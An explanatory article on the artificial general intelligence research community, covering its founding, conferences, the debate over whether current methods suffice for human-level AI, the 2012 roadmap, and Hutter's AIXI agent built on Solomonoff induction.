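# The artificial general intelligence research community: its approaches, its claim that current methods suffice, and its relation to AI safety

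## Who are the AGI researchers, and why did they form their own field?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that can learn and act across many kinds of tasks and settings, as people can, instead of only the one its designers intended. AGI is also the name of a small research field that formed between 2001 and 2008, when a few dozen researchers, many of them at the margins of AI, came together to work on AI's original goal of building a thinking machine. They produced a book, then a workshop and an annual conference, and later a journal and a society. Many believed that the methods needed for human-level AI already existed or were close at hand, at a time when few AI researchers would discuss the subject openly. Some also argued early on about whether such a machine would be safe.

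Most people now hear the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the other frontier laboratories, the companies that train the largest AI models. The AGI community is a different group, made up of the researchers around the AGI conference and its journal and society. It is older than most of those companies and far smaller, and a few people have belonged to both groups.

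### From thinking machines to special-purpose programs

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University and one of the community's founders, gives its own account of what went wrong with AI. His online introduction to the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang 2007, last revised February 2026), begins with the early decades, when AI researchers openly aimed to build a machine with human-comparable intelligence. Several ambitious projects tried, and all failed. Partly because the problem had turned out to be so hard, mainstream AI moved in the 1970s and 1980s to problems in single domains and special-purpose solutions. Wang thinks the result is a collection of loosely related subfields with no common foundation.

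That history comes from a partisan, but people with no stake in the dispute give the same outline. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* says that human-like intelligence proved elusive for decades, while engineers made much greater progress on chess, medical diagnosis, forecasting and driving. The turn to special-purpose systems therefore produced results, and any complaint about it has to account for them.

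The community calls what came out of the turn "narrow AI", meaning AI for one task or a fixed set of tasks. A chess program of the 1990s, for example, could beat the world champion but could not play draughts. The contrasting term is artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2012 volume on the field's foundations, Wang and Goertzel treat intelligence as a general-purpose capability that includes the ability to generalise to fundamentally new areas. Kühnberger, Rudolph and Wang (2013), in *Report on the Sixth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*, more practically describe an AGI system as one that works in environments it does not know in advance, on tasks for which nobody specifically designed it.

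Beyond that rough agreement the definition is in dispute, and most of the trouble comes from the word "general". Critics sometimes take it to mean a system that can solve every problem, which according to Wang no AGI researcher has ever proposed. He finds other readings in actual use:

- An AGI can solve whatever humans can solve. On this reading large language models look like the right path, and it is the one most people outside the field assume.
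- An AGI can solve every problem that a computer could solve in principle. This fits AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal general agent, which is exact but which no computer can run.
- An AGI can *try* any problem that someone can represent to it, with whatever knowledge and time it happens to have. This fits Wang's own system, NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System). He concedes that critics find it vague.

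Two researchers can therefore agree about everything a program does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

Symbolic AI stores knowledge as explicit statements and rules, and the program reasons by manipulating them. Cyc, whose team expected to encode at least a million facts of everyday common sense, is one of the purest examples. A neural network consists of many simple connected units and learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections, without storing explicit statements. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, usually with further training to follow instructions, reason and use tools. ChatGPT runs on one. LLMs did not exist when the AGI community formed, and neural networks were then one option among many.

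### Who coined the term

The first use of the term "artificial general intelligence" that anyone in the community has pointed to is in a 1997 paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote it for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology, a meeting on the prospect of building things molecule by molecule. He was also early to write about risk, arguing that self-replicating factories, or a weapons industry that AI had fully automated, would make a confrontation between equally matched states unstable. Each side would fear falling behind and would feel pressure to strike or arm first.

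He used the term "advanced artificial general intelligence" for the kind of AI that could run such an industry. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples were running a mine or a factory, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence and planning a battle. The systems did not have to resemble the brain or be conscious, as long as they could do the work in a person's place.

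Nobody seems to have adopted the phrase. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel, a mathematician turned AI entrepreneur, and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about attempts to build powerful, broadly capable AI. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that their provisional title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", which Goertzel did not love.

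The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same idea. Goertzel and Pennachin objected that it implied everyone else's systems, including the chess machine Deep Blue, were "weak", which seemed needlessly insulting. They also objected that philosophers already used the term for John Searle's thesis about whether a system that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General intelligence" had the advantage of recalling the *g* factor, the general ability that psychologists take IQ tests to measure. Goertzel still thought "general" was a flawed word, because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

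Goertzel wrote in that account, which dates from 2010 or later, that he had "not quite" invented the term. He took credit for spreading it, credited Legg with suggesting it, and added that someone had told him about Gubrud's article some years afterwards. In January 2026, however, Goertzel (2026) began *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* with the time twenty years earlier "when I first coined the term".

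Goertzel's older account is the better evidence because he gave it closer to the events and disclaimed credit he could easily have kept. It also matches what he told Muehlhauser (2013) in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. There he again named Legg as the source and Gubrud as an earlier user, whom he had met at the 2009 conference. Even the "twenty years" in the 2026 article points to 2006, when the book came out, rather than to the emails of about 2002. Gubrud used the phrase first, Legg arrived at it independently, and Goertzel made it the name of a field.

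### The book, the workshop and the conference

Goertzel told Muehlhauser that until about 2002 he had thought it hopeless to build wider interest in what he privately called "real AI". When he changed his mind, a main goal was to make it easier to attract money and volunteers to his own projects, though he also wanted to encourage other people's. The book was his first step, and he had to search for enough contributors who were doing relevant work and would let their names appear under such a heading.

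Sources date Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* anywhere from 2005 to 2007. Goertzel has given 2005 and Wang gives 2006. The dates vary because Springer's record lists the hardcover's release as 30 November 2006 and the electronic edition's as 17 January 2007, with a 2007 copyright. Contributors had already written most of the chapters in 2002 and 2003, as Goertzel notes in the preface to the next volume, Goertzel and Wang's *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (2007). Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber supplied mathematical theory that assumed nearly unlimited computing power. Wang described NARS, and Goertzel described his company's system, Novamente. Both systems were at fairly early stages.

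The push to build a community came from Bruce Klein, a futurist who was not an AI researcher and whose main interest was human immortality. Klein met Goertzel when he came to Maryland to film him for a documentary, and Goertzel persuaded him that the way to longer life was to build AGI systems that could solve the biology. Klein struggled to raise money for this from investors and concluded that the subject needed a higher profile before anyone would fund it, so he and Goertzel organised a workshop. Admission was free, and the two men covered the costs themselves, with Klein paying the larger share.

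The workshop took place on 20–21 May 2006 in Bethesda, just outside Washington, and about 40 researchers came. Goertzel (2007) called it probably "the first large scale collision between academic AI guys and radical futurists". The academic and industrial side included Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis and Sam Adams, who led an IBM project to simulate a mind on a computer. The futurists included Eliezer Yudkowsky, already known for his concern with "Friendly" AI, and Hugo de Garis, who wanted to build artificial brains out of evolved hardware. Goertzel was struck by how small the gap between the two camps was.

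One chapter of the proceedings collects some 70 definitions of intelligence. In another, Wang, Goertzel, Franklin and Alexei Samsonovich answer the same list of questions about their four rival designs, so that readers can compare them. Safety and timing were on the programme from the start. The meeting closed with two panels, one on how to ensure "responsible AGI" and the other on the bottlenecks to AGI and how soon it would come.

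The first full conference took place at the University of Memphis on 1–3 March 2008, and Wang, Goertzel and Franklin (2008) edited its proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence 2008*. The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* began in 2009 under Wang. The AGI Society, a nonprofit registered in Delaware in 2011, now runs the conference, which has taken place every year since 2008.

The journal has been less active than the conference. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that Wang had deliberately chosen quality over quantity. He added that in 2013 the journal was still not listed in the citation index that many universities use to decide which publications count. A paper there could therefore count for little at a young academic's own university. Goertzel put his time into the conference because he thought personal contacts would do more for the field.

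### What set them apart, and how the mainstream took it

AGI researchers disagreed with mainstream AI about the purpose of the field. Wang complained in *Artificial Intelligence* (2006) that AI was "not what it should be" because researchers worked on domain-specific problems instead of building general-purpose systems that adapt to their environment. He wrote elsewhere that many in the community saw AGI as simply the original AI, with the "G" added to distinguish it from the work that had taken over the name.

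They agreed on very little about how to reach the goal. Established figures such as John McCarthy and Nils Nilsson had already written about human-level AI, but in Goertzel's view those discussions tended to tie the goal to one approach. He deliberately wanted a meeting open to any approach that aimed at advanced general intelligence. Kühnberger and colleagues report that the conference holds all its talks in a single track, which is unusual for an AI meeting. This format helped because logicians and neuroscientists hear each other's talks.

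One drawback of this openness was that participants were not all trying to build the same thing. Wang sorts the projects by which aspect of human intelligence they try to reproduce: the structure of the brain, behaviour, problem-solving capability, a set of cognitive functions, or a general principle of rationality. He warns that the best way to reach one of these aims is usually a poor way to reach another. After twenty years, the community had still not converged on a common objective or technology.

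Some AGI researchers came from established AI research. Paul Rosenbloom, a regular at the conferences, had worked on Soar, one of the best-known projects in classical American AI, and Selmer Bringsjord's logic-based work descends from McCarthy's. Like the futurists, they were willing to state their goal publicly.

By Goertzel's account, admitting an interest in AGI took a good deal of courage. He told Muehlhauser that the 2006 workshop made him realise how many AI researchers had AGI ambitions, and even projects, but kept quiet about them because of the "reputation risk". In a talk in early 2007, he said the academics were more interested in general and superhuman intelligence "than they commonly liked to admit within the academic context". He estimated that at least 50 of the 2,000 people at an AI conference would now talk about human-level general intelligence, which he counted as progress.

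The objections themselves survive in the replies. In the introduction to the workshop volume, Wang and Goertzel answered a list of common doubts:

- AGI is impossible, or there is no such thing as general intelligence.
- Special-purpose systems do the job better.
- Existing AI already includes AGI.
- It is too early to work on AGI.
- The whole thing is hype, or it bears no fruit.
- AGI is dangerous.

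The point about special-purpose systems was probably the hardest to answer in 2006, since the track record supported it. Goertzel focused on the trend instead, and wrote in the preface that the "AGI Winter" was thawing.

Nearly all the testimony about stigma comes from the founders, who had an interest in presenting themselves as ahead of their time. The institutional record shows less hostility. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main learned society, has cooperated with the AGI conference since the first one in 2008, and its magazine published a paper on AGI that Goertzel wrote with co-authors from IBM and from classical AI. In 2013 the conference met in Beijing alongside the major international AI conference, with authors from 23 countries. Kühnberger and colleagues list AAAI's president-elect, Thomas Dietterich, among the keynote speakers.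 This doesn't contradict Goertzel, because a profession can give a fringe conference some support while its younger members still think it wiser not to be seen there. But it suggests that mainstream researchers tolerated the AGI researchers more than they fought them, and mostly went on with other work.

### AGI-26 and the frontier laboratories

In that early 2007 talk, Goertzel expected a renaissance of AGI research within 5 to 15 years, and thought one exciting announcement would be enough to start it. The revival came in that period. Wang dates it from 2012, when deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, began to produce striking results. But the work that drew public attention came from large companies and built on deep learning or combinations of existing AI techniques. Wang observes that since ChatGPT, many people think "AGI" and "LLM" are the same thing and have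 never heard of the alternatives.

The AGI conference has continued, and the AGI Society scheduled its nineteenth meeting, AGI-26, for 27–30 July 2026 at San Francisco State University and online. In May the AGI Society (2026) announced twelve speakers, including Karl Friston, a neuroscientist with an influential theory of how brains predict their surroundings; the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik; the biologist Michael Levin; Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of purely neural approaches; and Goertzel. In the announcement, Goertzel repeated his claim that LLMs will not reach human-level AGI through scaling, which means training the same kind of network with more computation and data.

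The themed sessions reflect the community's interests. One covered neural-symbolic and hybrid methods, which join neural networks to explicit reasoning. Two others covered theories from neuroscience. Predictive coding holds that a brain constantly predicts its inputs and learns from the errors, and active inference, Friston's extension of it, explains action in the same terms. A fourth session was for "practical proto-AGI systems", working programs that their builders regard as early steps toward AGI. No themed session covered large language models. The society also scheduled an Investor Day, some twenty years after Klein looked for investors.

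The community's current size is hard to judge. The AGI Society's *The 19th Annual AGI Conference* claims more than 500 live and virtual attendees a year, while the announcement of May 2026 says the series has welcomed "over 1,000" people since 2008. Both figures come from publicity, and both can be true only if mostly the same people keep returning or the larger audiences are recent. AGI-26 offers four paper prizes totaling $3,500.

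Only one of the twelve speakers, Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind, came from a frontier laboratory. The year before, a research manager from Meta was among the keynote speakers. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, spoke at earlier conferences. People from the AGI community have also gone on to work at frontier laboratories, most visibly Legg. The two groups know each other and sometimes speak at the same events, but they publish in different places and mostly pursue different methods. Wang's page of representative AGI projects has a single entry, "ChatGPT", for all large language models, alongside entries for projects such as AIXI and Cyc.

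## What does it mean to say that current methods suffice?

Whether known methods are enough for AGI depends on what the machine must be able to do. Wang's readings of the word "general" imply very different requirements.

In *Aspects of Artificial General Intelligence*, their 2007 introduction to the workshop volume, Wang and Goertzel wrote that an AGI has "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". They rejected the naive reading that an AGI solves every problem. By their standard, a newborn child already has general intelligence, and a machine could qualify even if it failed every exam when first switched on. Such potential is very hard to test for.

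If "general" means able to solve whatever humans can solve, a test is easier to imagine. Critics call this reading anthropocentric and behaviouristic, because it measures machines against humans and ignores how they get their answers. Alan Turing raised a similar objection to his own imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He granted that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He thought the objection was strong, but said people need not worry about it if a machine could play the game well.

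The other two readings give odd results. If an AGI must solve every computable problem, AIXI already provides the theory, and the open question is whether a program that needs only a practical amount of computation can come close enough to be useful. If an AGI only has to *try* any problem that someone can represent to it, known methods may already suffice, since a system can try a problem and do badly. People who say that current methods suffice almost always mean for human-level AI, so that is the reading that matters in this dispute, even for researchers who prefer another definition.

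### Five targets and three paths

Researchers who agree on the human reading can still disagree about which part of human intelligence to reproduce. Wang attaches a reason and a difficulty to each of his five targets:

- Structure: the brain produces intelligence, so copy the brain. Some biological detail may be impossible to copy, or pointless.
- Behaviour: make the machine act as people do. Some of what people do has psychological or social causes that a machine need not share.
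- Capability: make the machine solve practical problems that only humans can solve now. No single problem defines intelligence, and special-purpose solutions are inflexible.
- Function: reproduce the mind's functions, such as learning, planning and perceiving. Existing techniques for them are fragmented and rigid.
- Principle: find the general rules by which a rational system does the right thing. One theory may not explain everything that intelligence involves.

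He also distinguishes three ways to build an AGI system. Researchers on the hybrid path develop each function with whatever technique suits it, then connect the functions. Those on the integrated path design the whole architecture first, then the modules to fit it. Those on the unified path start from one core technique and extend it step by step. His current table sorts thirteen projects by target and path.

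| Target | Hybrid | Integrated | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | – | – | AERA, AIXI, NARS |
| Function | – | OpenCog, Sigma, Soar | SNePS |
| Capability | – | – | Cyc |
| Behaviour | – | ACT-R, LIDA, MicroPsi | ChatGPT |
| Structure | – | – | HTM |

Soar, Sigma, ACT-R, LIDA and MicroPsi are cognitive architectures, which are fixed designs of memories, processes and control meant to support all of a mind's functions. OpenCog is Goertzel's open-source framework. SNePS is a logic-based system for agents that reason and use language. HTM (Hierarchical Temporal Memory) models the neocortex. AERA starts from a small "seed" of code and builds its own models of what it experiences.

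The hybrid column is empty, as it was in Wang's first version of the table, from June 2007. None of the projects Wang lists takes the hybrid path of connecting, for example, a vision program to a planner and a language program. Outsiders probably picture that path when they hear that someone will build AGI by combining known methods. Wang and Goertzel report that most AGI researchers think nobody can build a general system by bundling special-purpose ones.

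Eight of the thirteen projects in the 2007 table are still there. Two of them, Soar and ACT-R, have moved from the unified column to the integrated one. Soar's developers tried for many years to use as few mechanisms as possible, with a single way of learning. They later added three more ways of learning so that the system could capture all the knowledge available to it while it worked. All three were of a familiar kind, so Soar's history fits the idea that known methods are enough. It also suggests that researchers can find out how many of these methods they need only by building systems.

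### Four claims that people run together

Much of the argument about AGI goes wrong because one person defends a modest claim and another attacks a bolder one. At least four are in circulation:

1. Possibility: a machine can have human-level general intelligence.
2. Sufficiency: researchers already know the ideas they need, and have only to combine or complete them.
3. Scaling: today's neural networks will get there with more computation, data and parameters.
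4. Timing: it will happen within decades.

If scaling will produce AGI, then known methods are enough to build it, and if known methods are enough, then AGI is possible. Neither implication holds in reverse. Goertzel, for example, thinks that scaling will fail but that known methods are enough. None of these three claims implies a date, although people who say known methods are enough usually add that AGI could be built in the foreseeable future.

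According to Wang, the AGI community unanimously believes that AGI is possible. Other AI researchers were divided. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College attended by many prominent AI researchers and a group of graduate students. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 said that machines would *never* simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. "Every other aspect" is a demanding standard, and some of the 50 might have accepted that a machine could do most human jobs, but the number is still striking for an AI conference.

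Some researchers clearly claim that current methods suffice, though mostly about their own designs. A chapter in *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* on a framework called attention machines starts from the hypothesis that "most characteristics of human-level intelligence are exhibited by some existing algorithm". No single algorithm has them all, so the remaining work is to build hybrids in which one algorithm's strengths make up for another's weaknesses. The OpenCog project's own description, which Wang quotes, goes further. It hypothesizes that the design, if fully implemented and tested on a reasonably large network of computers, will produce an AGI at the human level and eventually beyond. Sigma's developers likewise hold that progress now depends on blending existing work on cognitive architectures and graphical models (which represent which variables depend on which).

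Goertzel made a more careful claim in his preface to the 2007 volume, writing that the field had a "sufficiently rich intellectual toolkit" to think about AGI in detail and make serious attempts at designing it. Those tools could be enough for a serious attempt without being enough for it to succeed.

In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, a reply to an essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, Marcus denies that current methods suffice. He accepts that researchers may have found some of the prerequisites of AGI, but calls it "considerable overreach" to presume they have invented all the most important ones. Many experts were at least unsure. When Müller and Bostrom asked in 2012 and 2013 which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, 32.5% of respondents chose methods that were "completely unknown". Respondents could choose several answers, so this does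 not mean a third of them thought known methods hopeless. But those from the AGI conference did not differ significantly from the other groups on this answer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the community as a whole believed it already had everything it needed.

Unqualified statements of the scaling claim are harder to find. In the passages Wang selects to represent ChatGPT, OpenAI calls GPT-4 the latest milestone in its effort to scale up deep learning, and the Microsoft researchers who studied the model call it "a significant step towards AGI". Neither statement implies that further scaling will be enough to reach AGI.

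As for timing, Goertzel and Pennachin's first book distinguished AGI work from ordinary AI as "explicitly focused on engineering general intelligence in the short term". That describes an aim, and Goertzel admitted in the 2007 preface that it was hard to predict objectively how close success was. Wang dismisses any claim that AGI will arrive in a certain year as personal opinion. An opponent can reject only the timing. LessWrong's *AGI skepticism*, a reference page on an online forum, quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter as saying that AGI "might happen someday" but probably not "in the next couple of centuries".

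Müller and Bostrom describe the AGI community as a small minority who believe that the moment has come to pursue general AI directly, "with the traditional methods". The first half of this description is right. Wang and Goertzel wrote much the same in 2012, saying that researchers can work on general intelligence now and need not postpone it. But this is advice about when to start, and a person can follow it while believing that a crucial idea is still missing, and may even start for that reason. "Traditional methods" fits less well, because Wang and Goertzel say that AGI researchers took some of their theories from mathematics, psychology and computer science, and invented others specially for AGI. The whole community believes that general AI is possible and wants to start working on it, but only particular projects within it bet that current methods suffice.

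### The argument for sufficiency

Put together from what its supporters write, the argument runs as follows:

1. Intelligence is computable: some program, running on a machine that people could build, would have it.
2. Researchers can list the functions that make up intelligence.
3. For each function on the list, a known method covers it.
4. Engineers can make these methods work together in one system.

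If all four premises hold, known methods are enough.

Most people in AI accept some version of computability. The objection that the brain is too complex for any mathematical model to capture perfectly does not refute it, because a machine can be intelligent without being a perfect copy of a brain. Even if the objection is true of today's mathematics, it does not rule out other mathematics. The weak spot is the amount of computing power required. Soar's developers describe complete rationality as the ability to use all available knowledge on every task. They say it is out of reach because retrieving the relevant knowledge becomes too complex as the store of knowledge grows, the tasks become more varied and the time to respond shrinks, so they settle for an approximation. A program that would need more computing power than anyone will ever have does not support the sufficiency claim. The premise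 therefore has to be that intelligence is computable with the computing power people can obtain, and no theorem guarantees that.

The list of functions is a bigger problem, because AGI researchers tried to write one.

### The 2012 roadmap

In October 2009, a group of researchers met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to draw up a roadmap to AGI. Adams, Arel, Bach and nine colleagues published the resulting paper, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, in 2012. They thought that, aside from technical and theoretical difficulties, the greatest obstacle to progress was the lack of a common framework for collaborating and comparing results.

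They borrowed their goal from Nils Nilsson, who had proposed building general-purpose, educable systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do for pay. They also took eight characteristics of environments, tasks and agents, and twelve requirements for an architecture, from John Laird and Robert Wray. The first requirement is that the system should not need reprogramming for a new task. They then described seven scenarios as milestones. In one, a system has to learn a wide range of video games, including some its developers have never seen, using only the picture, the sound and the controller. In another, based on a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot enters an unfamiliar house, finds the kitchen and makes coffee. They thought most ten-year-olds could do this after a little practice.

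What they could not agree on is at least as informative:

- They had no shared definition of general intelligence, only a pragmatic goal.
- They began with neither a well-defined starting point nor an agreed destination, because the existing approaches assume different initial states. They settled on following human development from birth to adulthood.
- They listed 14 broad areas of competence, from perception and memory to social interaction, but called the list intuitive and said that a precise one was beyond current science. They doubted that it was either necessary or sufficient.
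- They declined to put the competences in order. Researchers in deep learning and developmental robotics tend to start with perception and movement, and logicians with language and inference, so any order would have favoured somebody.
- They found no obvious way to define a precise measure of progress.

Adams and colleagues suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a system that did well on tasks covering half the areas, in several scenarios, would represent very substantial progress, and that its builders could claim to be "almost there" at 90%. This treats the areas as if they were equally hard and progress on them could be added up. If the last tenth contains the ability that makes the others general, a system at 90% could still be far from general intelligence. Adams and colleagues also saw a related danger, that someone could pass a long list of tasks with a "big switch statement", a crude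 program that picks the right narrow specialist for each one.

The people with the strongest interest in a list of functions produced one but said not to trust it. The sufficiency claim could still be true, since a machine might have all the functions of intelligence even if nobody can name them. But without an agreed list, nobody can prove the claim by checking that known methods cover each function.

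### Does a known method cover each function?

Even the attention-machine hypothesis covers only *most* characteristics of human-level intelligence, and it depends on what it means for an algorithm to "exhibit" one. Wang warns that when researchers say a system has some capability, they have often demonstrated one instance of it without showing that the system has it in general. For example, a program that plans a route has exhibited planning, but it may be no use for planning a wedding.

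The roadmap is evidence that the methods available around 2011 did not cover every part of general intelligence. Adams and colleagues listed visual perception and fine motor control among the unsolved parts, and proposed to "finesse" them in some scenarios by using a rough substitute or even a hidden human. They also wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated a scalable way for a system to work out which of its past actions contributed to a later success.

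From 2012, deep learning transformed computer vision, largely through kinds of neural network that researchers had known for decades, trained with much more data and faster chips. Anyone who had said in 2011 that a known method would be enough for vision would have been roughly right, but could not have proved it. "Known" can mean that someone has shown the method doing the job, or only that the method is already in the literature. The argument that known methods suffice is much safer in the second sense, but then its supporters cannot cite working systems as evidence, and they are guessing which old idea will turn out to be enough.

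A chapter in *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* argues that evolution equipped people with compact mental programs for the kinds of problem that nature posed, and that people can build programs for new problems only when sufficient guidance is already in place. On this view, general-purpose techniques may not reproduce human abilities, because those abilities depend heavily on guidance, and an AGI project could have every algorithm it needs and still lack what evolution supplied.

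The argument also weakens simply because it has to be right so many times. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that intelligence needs ten functions, and that for each one the chance that a known method covers it is 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that known methods cover all ten is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

If a researcher is 90% confident that current methods suffice for each function, and these judgments are independent, the probability that the methods suffice for 14 functions, the number of areas in the roadmap, is about 0.23. To be 90% confident about even ten functions together, the researcher would have to be about 99% confident about each.

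A defender of sufficiency has two good answers. First, researchers often have more than one candidate method for a function. If each of the ten functions had two candidates, each with an independent 0.9 chance of working, the chance that all ten functions could be achieved would rise to about 0.90. Second, the functions may not be independent. If one learning method handles perception, language and planning alike, they succeed or fail together, and in the extreme case the chance for all ten is the same 0.9 as for one. This makes the unified path attractive but also risky, because a flaw in the core technique then affects every function.

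### Can the methods work together?

The 0.35 is only the chance that the parts exist, and joining them may be difficult. Laird and Wray, whom Adams and colleagues quote, point out that an architecture that meets some of the requirements may not be extendable to the rest without losing the ones it already meets.

A chapter in the 2007 volume raises a more radical objection. In a complex system, it can be practically impossible to derive the behavior of the whole from the rules its parts follow. If intelligence involves some of this complexity, as the chapter argues it must, then designers cannot predict the assembled mind's behavior by analyzing its components. The chapter recommends systematic experiments in which researchers vary the mechanisms and observe what the whole system does. This leaves open whether known methods suffice, but it implies that even a complete-looking design on paper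 is poor evidence that they do.

On the other side, Goertzel and colleagues argue in a chapter of the 2012 volume on the field's foundations that rival AGI architectures are fundamentally compatible and differ mainly in which parts of cognition they emphasise. Wang and Goertzel summarise the chapter's central hypothesis, "cognitive synergy", as the claim that the processes in a mind must actively help one another to solve problems. If that is right, combining the parts could improve each of them, but the outcome would depend on how well they were combined, and somebody would have to discover how to do it. A new principle of integration would be a new idea, so a strict defender of the claim that current methods suffice could not count it as known in advance. This is the argument's most vulnerable premise, and only a working system could settle it.

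### The objections of 2007

In 2007 Wang and Goertzel answered doubts about the whole enterprise, and their replies vary in strength. The best one answers the objection that general intelligence doesn't exist. Critics could cite psychologists on this point. Charles Spearman proposed a single general factor in 1904, but later researchers found that one person's skills can be very uneven, and Howard Gardner divided intelligence into eight kinds. Wang and Goertzel's definition, the potential to solve any problem given proper experience, does not depend on who is right, because a system could have uneven skills and still be able to learn in any domain. Their reply didn't persuade every contributor to their own book, since the chapter on evolution's compact programs concludes that human intelligence is "not in fact general".

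They answered the objection that AI already includes AGI by arguing that general-purpose AI has its own set of problems, which neither includes all of mainstream AI's problems nor is wholly included in them. This was a fair description in 2007, but it is less convincing now that Wang's table includes ChatGPT, which came out of mainstream machine learning.

Some people still object that special-purpose systems do better. An article in Machine Learning Times argues that systems benefit immensely from specialising even as computing power grows, so limited resources should go to one valuable goal at a time. This is usually correct for a fixed task, but generality can matter when the task changes. The roadmap's example is Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. To move it to health care or a call centre, engineers would have had to reprogram much of it and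 have people score the relevant data, which Adams and colleagues compare to a person needing brain surgery for each new kind of job. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how often the task changes and how much work each change takes, which vary from one use to another.

Goertzel's remark about the toolkit is a good enough reason for a few dozen people to make a start, despite the complaint that it was too early. It does not show that they would succeed soon. The roadmap's scenarios use hidden humans, which suggests that the critics had a point about perception.

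The founders were franker about their lack of results than their critics might have expected. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the first AGI book, Pennachin and Goertzel called some narrow programs extremely successful at what they do and described the book's own projects as aimed at general intelligence. In his preface to the second book, Goertzel wrote that no one had created a program with even roughly human-level general intelligence. That admission is a real answer to the charge of hype, but he opened himself to the charge again by predicting in the same preface that the field would look dramatically more advanced in another two or three years.

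The last objection was that AGI is dangerous. In the current version of his introduction, Wang writes that most AGI researchers expect their work to benefit humanity, given the available evidence. He adds that crucial safety problems remain open, so research should speed up to solve them. This conclusion follows only if faster research produces those solutions before it produces a dangerous system.

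## Can general intelligence be built from a single principle?

Deriving general intelligence from one principle would remove the need for an agreed list of mental functions or a way to make a dozen methods cooperate. Three of the projects in Wang's table, AIXI, NARS and AERA, attempt this. Wang warns that one theory may not cover every aspect of intelligence, and that warning applies to all three.

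Hutter's AIXI and Wang's NARS start from opposite assumptions about computing power. Hutter asks what a perfect agent would do with unlimited computing power, and treats the shortage of it as a practical problem for later. Wang thinks intelligence exists because computing power is scarce, so a theory that assumes an unlimited supply doesn't describe intelligence.

### Solomonoff induction

AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its world, and Hutter took its method of learning from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. Learning is difficult because any finite set of observations fits many explanations. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which most people continue with 10. But the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also produces those four numbers when $k$ runs from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. People answer 10 because they prefer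 the simpler rule, a habit that philosophers call Occam's razor.

In the 1960s Solomonoff made this preference exact. He treated each possible explanation as a computer program that outputs the data, and gave a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so that every extra bit halves the weight. He discarded programs that contradict the data and combined the predictions of the rest according to their weights, so that long programs contribute only a little.

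Suppose that only two programs fit everything an agent has seen, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Dividing each by their sum, 5/32, gives 0.8 and 0.2. The agent now has to choose between two actions:

- The first pays 1 if the shorter program is right and nothing otherwise, so the agent can expect $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$.
- The second pays 5 if the longer program is right and nothing otherwise, so the agent can expect $0.2 \times 5 = 1.0$.

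The agent should take the second action, although it will probably earn nothing. If it earns nothing, the longer program's prediction was false, so the agent discards that program and takes the first action from then on.

When the task is only to predict, Solomonoff's predictions are guaranteed to converge rapidly to the true probabilities as long as some computable process generates the data, as Hutter explained in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, adds that no other predictor makes fewer mistakes on average over all computable environments.

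### From prediction to action

AIXI combines this predictor with planning. It acts in cycles. In each one it chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

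The symbols have these meanings:

- $k$ is the current cycle and $m$ is the last one of the agent's life.
- $a_k$, $o_k$ and $r_k$ are the action, observation and reward in cycle $k$.
- $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. It is also called the reference machine.
- $q$ is a program that might be the environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits.

The equation is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights, as Solomonoff defined them, of all programs that would output exactly that sequence of observations and rewards in response to the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The bracket is the total reward still to come. Each $\sum$ to the left of the bracket averages over what the environment might do in one cycle, and each $\max$ represents the agent choosing its best action when that cycle arrives. The $\arg\max$ at the front picks the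 action with the highest expected total reward.

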